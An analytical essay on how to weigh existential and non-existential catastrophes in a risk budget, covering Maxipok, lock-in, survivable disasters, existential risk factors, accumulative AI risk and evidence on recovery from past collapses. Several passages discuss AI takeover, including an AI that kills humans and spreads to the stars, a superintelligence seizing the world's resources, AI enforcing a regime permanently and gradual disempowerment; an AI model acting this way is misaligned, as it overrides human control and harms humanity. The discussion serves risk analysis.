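On the EA Forum, the commenter simon 1 defended a version of convergence. If future people want to do what is right but are unsure what that is, sharing evidence and arguments should bring their moral beliefs together. Their societies would end up alike, whether or not those beliefs were correct. This could support Maxipok, because surviving futures would differ little in value even if they were all far from the best. But simon 1 accepts that the argument fails for people who care about particular things.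 Somebody who wants to help chickens and somebody who wants to help cows won't agree merely by pooling information. Surveillance states would also make it harder to pool information.

### A ceiling on value

Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, and most surviving civilisations would get close to it. In one version, the value of an outcome is a function *f* of total wellbeing, where *f* always rises with wellbeing but never passes a certain level. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which has a limit of 1. Suppose total wellbeing in the free future is 10 units and surveillance halves it to 5. Since tanh(10) is almost 1 and tanh(5) is about 0.9999, surveillance reduces the future's value by only about 0.01%. If value were proportional to total wellbeing, the reduction would be 50%.

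MacAskill and Assadi think this idea has intuitive appeal. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who live in peace, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They wouldn't trade a guarantee of this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however good. So by their intuitions, it has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future.

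However, the ceiling supports Maxipok only if it falls within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already, or humanity's long survival would add little. A ceiling also makes today's decisions depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, since they add to the same total. If there are many aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so halving humanity's wellbeing would remove close to half of the value humanity could add.

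Another problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit. MacAskill and Assadi consider a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering. Making that future ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, but a utopia ten times bigger doesn't seem ten times better. Humanity's descendants could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If utopia in one of them has close to the maximum possible value, while suffering adds up across all of them, even a tiny chance of the worst future could outweigh everything good. Someone who accepted this would conclude that human survival is bad in expectation, which is the opposite of what Maxipok's defenders want.

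simon 1 doubts that vast numbers of future beings would have lives worse than death, because they could end those lives. The main exception, the comment says, would be suffering that somebody creates deliberately as a threat. This makes the worst futures less likely, but it depends on the sufferers being free to die, which a cruel ruler could prevent. And the probability that matters in this argument is only about one in 10^22.

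### The best uses of resources

The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that creates the most pleasure per joule. On this view, a civilisation that fills the universe with valorium has an enormously good future, and any other achieves almost nothing by comparison. A free society and a surveillance state would then be about equally worthless on this scale if neither produced valorium.

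The precise version of this claim requires the best uses to be over a thousand times as valuable as the average of other likely uses that do some good. Showing that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough to establish this, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, such as cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed, but some reports suggest that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that the few seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, or perhaps all of it. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

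On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure works similarly. Each doubling of the input would then add the same small amount of pleasure. Both could be true, because pleasure might follow this rule for any one source while some sources are much better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and either may be many times better than ice cream.

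MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two versions of the next ten years. In one, every moment is as good as the best experiences of their lives. In the other, they have three days of the best experience possible, then a neutral state for the rest. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is several thousand times better than their own best should choose the three days. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are either clearly better or not clearly worse. They admit that we may lack the imagination to judge, and that evolution didn't design humans for wellbeing, so other beings might have much higher peaks. They remain agnostic about the whole claim.

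### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, different groups might use their shares differently. If groups that choose the best uses control 30% of the reachable universe, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value. Any percentage is possible, so there's no reason to expect the value of futures to fall into only two clusters. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

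simon 1 thinks this could work the other way. If there are only a few groups, the total depends on which of them get the most. But with a vast number of groups, good and bad choices average out, so most surviving futures would have similar total value and the priority would be to reach that point without going extinct. This is right if the groups develop independently. But if every settlement inherits the same surveillance system, or the same law on the rights of digital minds, one early decision affects the average across all of them. How much a disaster this century matters may therefore depend on whether it changes something that all later groups share.

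MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to its denial should average the two, and the average isn't dichotomous. In the world-government example, the 5% loss disappears if Dichotomy is true and remains if it is false. With 50% credence in each, the expected loss is 2.5%, still greater than the 1% gain from preventing extinction. The government is the better choice only for someone more than 80% confident in Dichotomy.

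This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same either way. If the best futures would be far better were Dichotomy true, then even someone who thought it unlikely should mostly act as if it were true. MacAskill and Assadi see no good reason to think this about convergence or a ceiling on value. They concede that some ways of comparing moral theories give this result for the claim about the best uses of resources. But the same reasoning would give even more influence to a theory on which the best uses are 100,000 times better, and more still to one on which they are ten billion times better. The expected value becomes infinite, which suggests that the method is flawed.

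### Whether smaller effects wash out

One could reject Dichotomy and still defend Maxipok by arguing that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. Dictatorships fall, wars end and values change, so perhaps the surveillance states would be gone in a few thousand years, leaving the rest of a very long future unaffected. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism.

They reply that persistence scepticism doesn't support Maxipok. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, the goal should be to keep some civilisation of human origin going. An AI system that killed all humans and then spread to other stars would be such a civilisation. A persistence sceptic would therefore have no long-term reason to try to prevent AI takeover, which is the main item in most existential-only budgets. In a comment on the EA Forum, MacAskill puts the chance that an event by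 2100 stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, because AI would probably go there even if it had disempowered humanity.

MacAskill and Assadi also think persistence scepticism is false, because civilisation could become locked into a state, such as a regime or set of values, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider such lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen.

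- AI could enforce a constitution or regime indefinitely. Human officials die or change their minds, but an AI system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals haven't changed.
- Groups could divide up space and keep what they take. Star systems are very far apart and hard to target, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wanted. The original division might therefore last.

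Earlier events can matter if they affect who is in charge when AGI arrives. A dictator might have only ten years in power at first, use them to secure another twenty, and then gain access to AGI, which would make the regime permanent.

simon 1 doubts that AI would hold a regime in place so reliably. An AI system would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it pursued its goals or even what it understood the words in its instructions to mean. It might also have reasons to act randomly at times, which could give people a chance to escape. Comparing itself with a backup would help against gradual drift in its goals. But an original copy that meets a situation its designers never imagined still has to decide what the constitution means there. Lock-in may be less certain than MacAskill and Assadi suggest, but even a 10% chance that a regime lasts forever would matter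 if the regime made the future much worse.

### Lock-in as an existential catastrophe

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed the expected-value definition of existential catastrophe with Toby Ord, made the most serious objections in the forum discussion. In a thread preserved in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that MacAskill and Assadi chose an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which needed an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. He finds it more appealing to claim only that most lock-ins that would predictably move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so an existential-only budget would already include them.

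How much an existential-only budget misses depends on what share of bad lock-ins are severe enough to count as existential. Suppose each bad lock-in destroys either 95% or 30% of the future's value, and only the 95% kind counts. The budget then captures 93% of the expected loss if four in five bad lock-ins are of that kind, but only 44% if one in five is.

Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that all lock-ins are so drastic. He says the word "most" matters to his claim, and he accepts the counterexample of a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. MacAskill and Assadi can answer that divided resources would make moderate losses common, but neither they nor Cotton-Barratt estimate how common. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction".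 That standard excludes more lock-ins than a definition with a 50% threshold would. MacAskill has separately complained that the term "existential risk" blurs two quite different ways of affecting the future.

Cotton-Barratt also objects that we should judge a rule of thumb like Maxipok by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, which one failure, like the world government case, can't establish. He wants practical guidance for finding better actions, and he thinks MacAskill and Assadi suggest some actions without showing that pursuing them would do more good than following Maxipok. This is a fair criticism of their advice to individuals. It is a weaker defence of existential-only accounting, because whoever sets a risk budget has to decide how much weight to give the exceptions, even if they choose zero.

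### From lock-in to mass-casualty events

MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing the focus on existential catastrophe with a wider category of "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of life that began on Earth by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when AGI arrives. In the comment quoted above, MacAskill says it is more likely than not that an event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He considers effects that anyone could predict less likely, but doesn't give a probability. His estimate covers events that include AI takeover, so it doesn't measure what an existential-only budget leaves out.

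The paper is about lock-in in general and doesn't show that mass-casualty events cause it. The surveillance example still needs some reason to think that a disaster would change the values or institutions that become permanent.

MacAskill has offered one such reason in other comments on the forum. He expects a civilisation that recovers from a non-existential catastrophe to have worse values than ours, because today's world is unusually democratic and liberal, and a second run of history would probably produce less democracy at the same level of technology. He adds that others have challenged him on this, that he doesn't think the case is very strong, and that there are obvious reasons why someone might be biased towards it. The argument also seems to apply mainly to collapses, because history wouldn't start again after a pandemic that killed 1% of people and left governments, laws and libraries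 in place.

A mass-casualty event would have to affect the long-run future through politics, as when a leader takes emergency powers and keeps them. AI makes this more plausible, because an AI-enabled attack might come shortly before the technology that could make those powers permanent. A dictatorship might then need to last only a decade, rather than centuries, to have a lasting effect.

We can use invented probabilities to estimate what this adds to a risk budget. Suppose that an attack which kills 80 million people has a 20% chance of leading to worldwide surveillance, that the surveillance then has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and that permanent surveillance removes 10% of the future's value. If the attack happens, the expected loss is 0.2% of that value, which is above the 0.1% threshold for a grand challenge. The severity weight is therefore 0.002, so a 2% chance of the attack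 adds only 0.004 percentage points to the budget. MacAskill thinks a clearer reason to worry about catastrophes that set civilisation back is that the survivors might have to live through the time of perils again.

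## How a survivable catastrophe could raise later existential risk

A disaster that most people survive can still make extinction more likely if survivors might have to go through the time of perils twice. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes several ways this could happen. He grants that the very long-term future outweighs everything else, so his argument shares a premise with existential-only accounting. If a pandemic makes a later existential catastrophe more likely, that increase is existential risk, and even accounting that ignores the pandemic's deaths should include it.

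### Level 1 and level 2 events

Someone with what Beckstead calls a "level 2 focus" would put nearly all their effort into preventing extinction. He argues for a "dual focus" that also covers level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, because they are usually much more likely and recovery from them is uncertain.

In the earlier example, level 1 pandemics were a hundred times as likely as extinction, so a 1% chance of a failed recovery made the two equally serious. Beckstead never gives a figure for that chance, but he concludes that the total risks are in the "same rough ballpark". In the example, that is true if the chance is around 1% but not if it is around 0.01%.

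Beckstead doesn't put the risk of lasting damage from a survivable catastrophe near zero, mainly because nobody knows what drives progress. He asked several historians and economists whether industrial civilisation was bound to appear. David Christian thought that some very general features, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution depended on an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, without which nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed this culture might end the progress it made possible. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, the owner couldn't be confident that it would still grow into a redwood.

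This ignorance is a good reason to think the chance is above zero, but it isn't enough to determine whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. It also gives less reason to worry about smaller disasters. By Beckstead's figures, the 1918 flu killed 3% to 5% of the world's population and the Second World War 2% to 4%. He accepts that neither seems to have put progress in jeopardy, though the war might have ended worse. The AI-designed pandemic that kills 80 million people, or 1% of the population, is too small to be a level 1 event. Giving it a large severity weight requires a specific mechanism by which it could raise later existential risk.

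### Stalled science and lost industry

Beckstead supposes that scientific progress depends on having enough scientists with tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside an expert, and enough students to learn it from them. It also needs innovators who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that support them all. Fairly few places are strong in innovative science. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stall progress for decades or end scientific culture.

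He calls one consequence a "risky stall". Research stops, and another catastrophe arrives before humanity develops technologies that might make it safer. During the stall, people can still use and spread the weapons they already have. To illustrate with invented figures, if existential risk is 1% per century, a 50-year stall adds about half a percentage point, and a thousand-year stall adds almost ten. If only natural risks remain, at say 0.01% per century, the thousand-year stall adds only about 0.1 points. These estimates assume that science would otherwise have ended the danger. If new technology is the main source of danger, a stall could just as well postpone it.

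A pandemic that killed 80 million people could cause a stall of a few decades without a collapse if the deaths were concentrated around the leading universities and laboratories, though one that spread evenly would leave most scientists alive. A stall of a thousand years would require far more destruction.

Resource depletion takes longer. During a long stall, people could keep burning fossil fuels without finding replacements, while climate change builds up over hundreds of years. If their descendants then lost industrial technology, they might have to redevelop it without the fuels that powered it the first time. The climate risk would arise from a long stall even if industry never collapsed.

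Under permanent stagnation, scientific culture never recovers, and humanity never develops technologies such as those needed to settle space. Losing those possibilities is harm enough without a second disaster. But science would have to fail everywhere, because one country that kept its laboratories could train the next generation of scientists for the rest of the world. A mass-casualty event is therefore very unlikely to be enough to cause permanent stagnation.

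### Authoritarianism, war and careless technology

Beckstead's other mechanisms work through politics, and they can operate while power stations, farms and governments are all still running.

A catastrophe that struck open societies hardest would shift power towards authoritarian ones. An authoritarian state as influential as the United States is today might hold back science or, with advanced technology, make its rule permanent, which is the lock-in that MacAskill and Assadi worry about. Values hostile to openness could also spread, and a more global culture would make it easier for them to dominate everywhere. The balance of power could shift without a collapse, either because a disaster weakened one side or because frightened voters in open societies accepted a ruler they would normally have rejected.

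A sufficiently extreme catastrophe could also lead to renewed war by undoing the conditions behind the decline in violence between states. Governments would then spend more on weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and Beckstead points out that a similar programme could be much more destructive with later technology. The eventual result might be a level 2 event at a time when humanity was already weakened.

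This chain only works if scientific research continues. A general collapse that closed the laboratories would also close the weapons programmes, so a mass-casualty event that leaves rival governments intact, afraid and well funded might be more dangerous through this chain than a collapse. Simply adding up the risks from all of Beckstead's mechanisms would also be a mistake, because the same disaster can't both end technological progress and speed up an arms race, at least not in the same places.

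The mechanism most relevant to AI is what he calls irrevocable technological mistakes. In this scenario, a catastrophe leaves the world more violent, with fewer people who are both highly capable and concerned for human welfare. Less careful scientists then develop powerful technology, perhaps under an authoritarian government. He thinks this would significantly raise the risk of somebody creating a superintelligent AI with the wrong values, and he has similar worries about genetic enhancement and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Losing 1% of the population would barely reduce the supply of careful engineers, but after an AI-enabled attack, a government that feared its rivals might tell its engineers to skip the safety tests.

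Beckstead also considers reasons a catastrophe might improve humanity's prospects. It might serve as a warning, which a later section covers. Some people think modern civilisation does more harm than good, for example because of how it treats animals and the environment. He disagrees, and says there are much cheaper ways to fix those problems. The more serious possibility is that a catastrophe sets industry back further than science and social progress, so that humanity is more mature by the time it builds advanced AI.

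He replies that it is very hard to prepare for such a technology decades in advance, because nobody yet knows what work it will need, whereas the character of the people and institutions in charge matters whenever it arrives. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about which of two large effects is bigger, and he says his overall view would be hard to justify formally. Someone who thinks safety research mostly needs more time could accept all of his mechanisms and still think a delay helps on balance.

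### Existential risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor, and anything that lowers it an existential security factor. He borrowed the approach from public health, where researchers count deaths by disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. His examples of risk factors include global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. He adds that many non-existential catastrophes are also risk factors, because they may leave humanity more vulnerable.

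He measures how much a factor *F* contributes to existential risk by subtraction:

$$\Pr(X \mid F = f_{\text{today}}) - \Pr(X \mid F = f_{\min})$$

*X* is an existential catastrophe within some period, *f*<sub>today</sub> is the factor's present level, and *f*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest level it could reach. Ord's example is war between great powers. He puts existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, or about 16.7%, and guesses that a tenth of this would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. The risk would then be 15%, so on these numbers great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the specific dangers in his book.

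The same subtraction works for the AI-designed pandemic. Suppose, with invented figures, that existential risk over the next century is 10% if the pandemic never happens and 15% if it does, and that the chance of the pandemic is 2%. Today's risk is then 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 15%, which is 10.1%. Without any chance of the pandemic it would be 10%, so the pandemic contributes 0.1 percentage points. The government with the 1% budget would raise its total from 0.6% to 0.7%.

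If the pandemic happens, humanity's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe falls from 90% to 85%, which gives the pandemic a severity weight of about 0.06. For the weight to reach 0.2, the most the government's budget allowed, the pandemic would have to raise later existential risk from 10% to 28%. Believing that requires great confidence in at least one of Beckstead's political mechanisms.

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, objects that probability theory doesn't separate the two ideas. If existential catastrophe is more likely given a great-power war, then a great-power war is also more likely given an existential catastrophe, because both statements mean only that the two tend to occur together. If bad government causes both, preventing the war would help less than the figures suggest. Ord's subtraction is useful only if the second term means the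 risk that would remain if somebody removed the factor. Greaves insists on a similar causal reading when she defines existential catastrophe.

The post also says that one thing can be both a risk and a risk factor, as climate change may be. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. Ord's 1.7 points cover both this direct risk and the danger that war adds to other risks, so someone who included both estimates in a budget would count the direct risk twice.

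The larger difficulty is estimating the numbers. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on Ord's book, asks how to estimate a causal effect on an event with little or no precedent. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a training programme, praises the idea of risk factors but finds no clear way to use it alongside Ord's other ways of ranking dangers. In its example, one person puts AI first because it has the highest probability, and another puts nuclear war first partly because it is also a risk factor.

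Ord's subtraction gives those two people a common unit, the percentage point, but they would still be comparing guesses. The four critics say there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

Risk factors can also change without any catastrophe. Ord later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and that the situation was "markedly worse than anyone anticipated" when he wrote the book.

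### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

Beckstead's chains start with one very deadly event. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how many smaller harms could do similar damage. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control of the world's resources to pursue its own goal. On her accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

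She borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through the connections and grows as other failures feed back into it, until at some threshold the whole system suddenly changes state. She concentrates on the economic, political and military systems, and illustrates the process with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

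- AI systems produce so much personalised propaganda and faked evidence that rational public debate becomes almost impossible.
- Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
- Democracies adopt mass surveillance much as authoritarian states have, and people censor themselves because somebody might be watching.
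- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one, and automated trading makes markets less stable.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't believe the authorities trying to restore order. AI errors that were minor before the crisis now spread through hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy at home to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

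Existential-only accounting could easily miss a process like this. Suppose five harms each remove 15% of the future's remaining expected value. Each is well below Greaves's lower threshold of 50%, but together they remove about 56%. A government that assessed each harm separately would count none of them against its budget.

### What the scenario would need

The scenario describes how these things might happen, and four claims would have to be true for it to be a likely route to existential catastrophe:

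1. AI harms weaken institutions faster than people can repair them.
2. Harms in different areas of life make one another worse more often than they set off a correction.
3. A society weakened in this way falls to a shock that a healthier one would survive.
4. The collapse is permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the first two. He objects that in Kasirzadeh's scenario all the feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and organised against them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people may decide not to go through.

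The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account governments respond with more surveillance. But she gives no general reason why correction should fail. In a footnote, she raises the open problem of how to recognise when a system is approaching the point where corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis.

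Resistance may not make the world safer, either. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, and his "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect transformative AI to arrive. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Ord similarly says that even the threat of economic stagnation or international breakdown could be a risk factor, since it might cause panic. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a steady slide into collapse, but his argument also suggests that a frightened society could badly damage itself before any AI system killed anybody.

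Work that builds on the accumulative hypothesis has tended to assume the second claim. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to jobs, arguing that lower shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could fuel polarisation and eventually cause "catastrophic transitions". The paper offers the Industrial Revolution as a parallel, but this is an odd precedent for a collapse because Beckstead counts it as part of humanity's unparalleled progress, despite the upheaval it caused.

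The third claim is central to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but her scenario illustrates it poorly. She says that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the attack in her scenario, which hits the power grids of three continents at once, would be a disaster in any society. To show that the earlier harms mattered, one would have to show that the same attack in a world with more trust and less inequality would lead to repairs and a recession rather than collapse. Researchers could look for this effect on a smaller scale, for instance by comparing how countries with high and low trust in government coped with similar blackouts or epidemics. Kasirzadeh herself says that the hypothesis needs simulations, checked against historical data and controlled experiments.

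She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. The modern world is much more connected, she says, and she cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Most of the world was working again within a few years of COVID-19.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace AI disasters from a hazardous use of AI to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and finally an existential outcome. They say that each transition, including the last, needs its own evidence, and they decline to estimate an overall probability. If each of the six transitions had a 50% chance given the one before, the chance of completing the chain would be about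 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. They also note that one disaster can lead to an existential outcome by several routes, so blocking one route doesn't settle the overall risk.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a gradual process that does not end in a crash. It lists Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, but in its account people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over the roles that gave them that influence. Sienicki and Sienicki would count this as existential only if the loss were permanent and people had no realistic way to regain control. Since it could happen without any deaths, it belongs under lock-in in a risk budget, regardless of how the budget treats mass-casualty events.

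In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a mass-casualty event could either help wear institutions down or be the final shock. The severity weight of the AI-designed pandemic would then depend on the condition of the society it struck. If the pandemic had a 0.1% chance of starting an unrecoverable collapse in a healthy society and a 5% chance in a badly weakened one, existential-only accounting would give it a weight of 0.001 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though the pathogen and the 80 million deaths were the same.

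## What past collapses show about recovery

Whether a pandemic has a 0.1% or a 5% chance of starting an unrecoverable collapse depends partly on how well people rebuild after disasters. Historians and archaeologists have studied many collapses, but they use the word loosely. According to Sabin Roman, in *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits this definition, although governments and farms in China carried on as before. The world's critical systems have never nearly all failed at once, so the evidence comes from smaller, more local disasters.

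### Population downturns over 30,000 years

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison. It uses radiocarbon dates from 16 published studies, each covering one region, from the Arctic to the tropics. Radiocarbon dating gives the age of organic remains such as charcoal and bone. More people leave more remains, so the number of dates from a period roughly indicates how many people lived then.

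For each region, the researchers fitted a curve of steady exponential growth and simulated the dates 1,000 times to see how far the index would stray from the curve by chance. They counted a downturn wherever the real index fell below the range that covered 90% of the simulations, and found 154 downturns.

| Length of downturn | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less | 47 | 31% |
| Between 50 and 100 years | 30 | 19% |
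| 100 to 500 years | 48 | 31% |
| More than 500 years | 29 | 19% |

The median was 98 years, so about half lasted more than a century. But the end of a downturn is only the point at which the index climbs back into the range that the growth curve allows, which can happen before activity returns to its old level. In 86% of cases it was still below that level. Riris and colleagues measure how much ground a population had regained with a score they call resilience:

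$$\text{resilience} = \frac{2\,|b-x|}{|b-x|+|b-e|}-1$$

*b* is the level of activity when the downturn began, *x* is the lowest level it reached, and *e* is the level at the end. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. If activity fell from 100 to 60 and climbed back to 90, the score would be 0.6. The median was 0.64, which for a population that ended below its starting level means regaining about 78% of what it lost. Often another downturn began before a region had fully recovered, so the 98 years is better read as the time it took to get through the worst of a disaster than the time it took to recover.

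Populations that had frequent downturns lost less in later ones and regained more. The frequency of downturns explained about 46% of the variation in how well populations withstood them and 29% of the variation in how well they recovered. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people who lived by marine foraging or a mixture of methods. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned more about their land and strengthened the networks that passed this knowledge on. If so, modern societies may be at a disadvantage, because few have practice recovering from a large loss of population.

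The researchers' measure of frequency makes this result harder to interpret. They divide the running count of downturns in a region by the length of the current downturn, so a short downturn scores as more "frequent" than a long one. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, as one would expect, some of the association would appear even if nobody learned anything. The running count also rises over time, so frequency partly measures how late a downturn came. The researchers left out studies that reported no downturns, and they could find no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns.

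### How long complex societies took to grow

Radiocarbon dates show how many people there were, but a population can shrink by a third and keep its farms, laws and tools. In *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (2024), Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer used the Seshat Global History Databank to study how societies gained those things. Seshat contains historical and archaeological information on more than 35 areas of the world at 100-year intervals. Its researchers combine nine measures, including a society's scale, levels of administration, and use of money and writing, into one complexity score, which Wand and Hoyer rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

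The scores in most areas start near 0, rise, and level off near 1, though the rise began at very different dates. To line them up, Wand and Hoyer set year zero in each area as the century in which its score first crossed a threshold between low and high complexity. They then fitted a single S-shaped curve to all the areas together:

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-c(t-d)}}+b$$

The curve rises from a lower plateau of *b* to an upper plateau of *a* + *b*. It is halfway up at time *d*, and *c* sets how steep it is. Refitting the curve to 1,000 random resamplings of the areas gave an estimate of about 2,500 years for the climb.

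The curve describes the data well but predicts later data less well. When Wand and Hoyer hid a random half of the data, it scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It scored 0.30 when they hid the last thousand years and predicted them from earlier data.

The estimate of 2,500 years also depends on the cut-offs chosen for the start and end of the climb. Looser cut-offs gave about 4,000 years. The first draft, Wand and Hoyer (2022), used 18 areas and only the stretch of each history that no conquest or similar break interrupted, which gave about 800 years. For the published version, Wand and Hoyer also checked each area directly and got a median of 2,100 years. They call the 2,500 years a guideline and an order of magnitude, which seems right, since their own choices change the estimate by a factor of five.

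The sample is a bigger problem for predicting whether a society will recover. The method had to discard 12 of the 35 areas in the data, including every area in Oceania and Australia, because they never crossed the threshold. So the 2,500 years is how long the climb took in places that made it. Wand and Hoyer suggest that the other areas might have followed the same path with more time, but their data can't show this. There is also little independent evidence to check it against. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative work on history, found eight studies of how social complexity evolved, and six of them used Seshat.

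Only a few areas grew more complex mainly through their own development. Elsewhere, new institutions came through conquest or the influence of neighbours. In the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, complexity rose in the late third millennium BCE with the Harappan culture. From about 1900 BCE, people abandoned several settlements, the remaining ones shrank, and trade with other regions declined. The next sharp rise came about 1,400 years later, in the middle of the first millennium BCE, when the Persian Achaemenid Empire conquered the area.

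Wand and Hoyer report that crises in which complexity falls sharply and later recovers occurred in all the areas they studied. No single set of governing institutions lasted through the whole rise in complexity in any of those areas. This suggests that complexity can return after a collapse, but the same society may not return with it.

### Jehn's 5,000 years

Florian Jehn, who writes a continuing review of research on societal collapse, combined these results to estimate how long recovery would take from the very bottom. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, divides the path into three steps:

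1. From hunting and gathering to early farming takes about 2,000 years. He bases this on the longer downturns in Riris and colleagues' data and on a review of early farming in the Near East, where the change took about that long.
2. From early farming to a complex pre-industrial society, something like medieval England, takes about 2,500 years. This is Wand and Hoyer's figure.
3. From there to an industrial economy takes about 500 years. In the countries that industrialised first, the share of workers in farming began to fall around 1500. About 300 years of slow change followed, and then 200 of fast change.

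The steps total 5,000 years. Jehn gave each step a range of possible lengths, drew random values from those ranges, and got 3,400 to 8,500 years for the whole path.

The first step is the weakest. Jehn treats the length of a downturn as the time a society needs to move from a lower level of organisation to a higher one, but many of the populations in the radiocarbon data were farming both when their downturn began and when it ended. He also says that most downturns took 100 to 500 years to recover from, but only 31% lasted that long, and many of those ended before the population had recovered. The Near Eastern evidence suits the purpose better, though it covers only one region.

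For most disasters, the full chain of recovery steps is much too long because it assumes that survivors have lost even farming. A pandemic or power grid failure would leave people who know how to grow food, along with books, tools and domesticated animals. Adding up only the remaining steps gives a very different answer for each starting point.

| Where survivors start | Time to an industrial economy, on Jehn's figures |
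|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 5,000 years |
| Early farming | About 3,000 years |
| Pre-industrial society | About 500 years |
| Pre-industrial farming, with industrial countries to learn from | About 50 years |

The last row is China, where the share of workers in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in 50 years with the help of technology other countries had already developed. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such countries to copy, but they might have the textbooks and the wreckage. It is hard to say whether their recovery would take closer to 50 years or 500.

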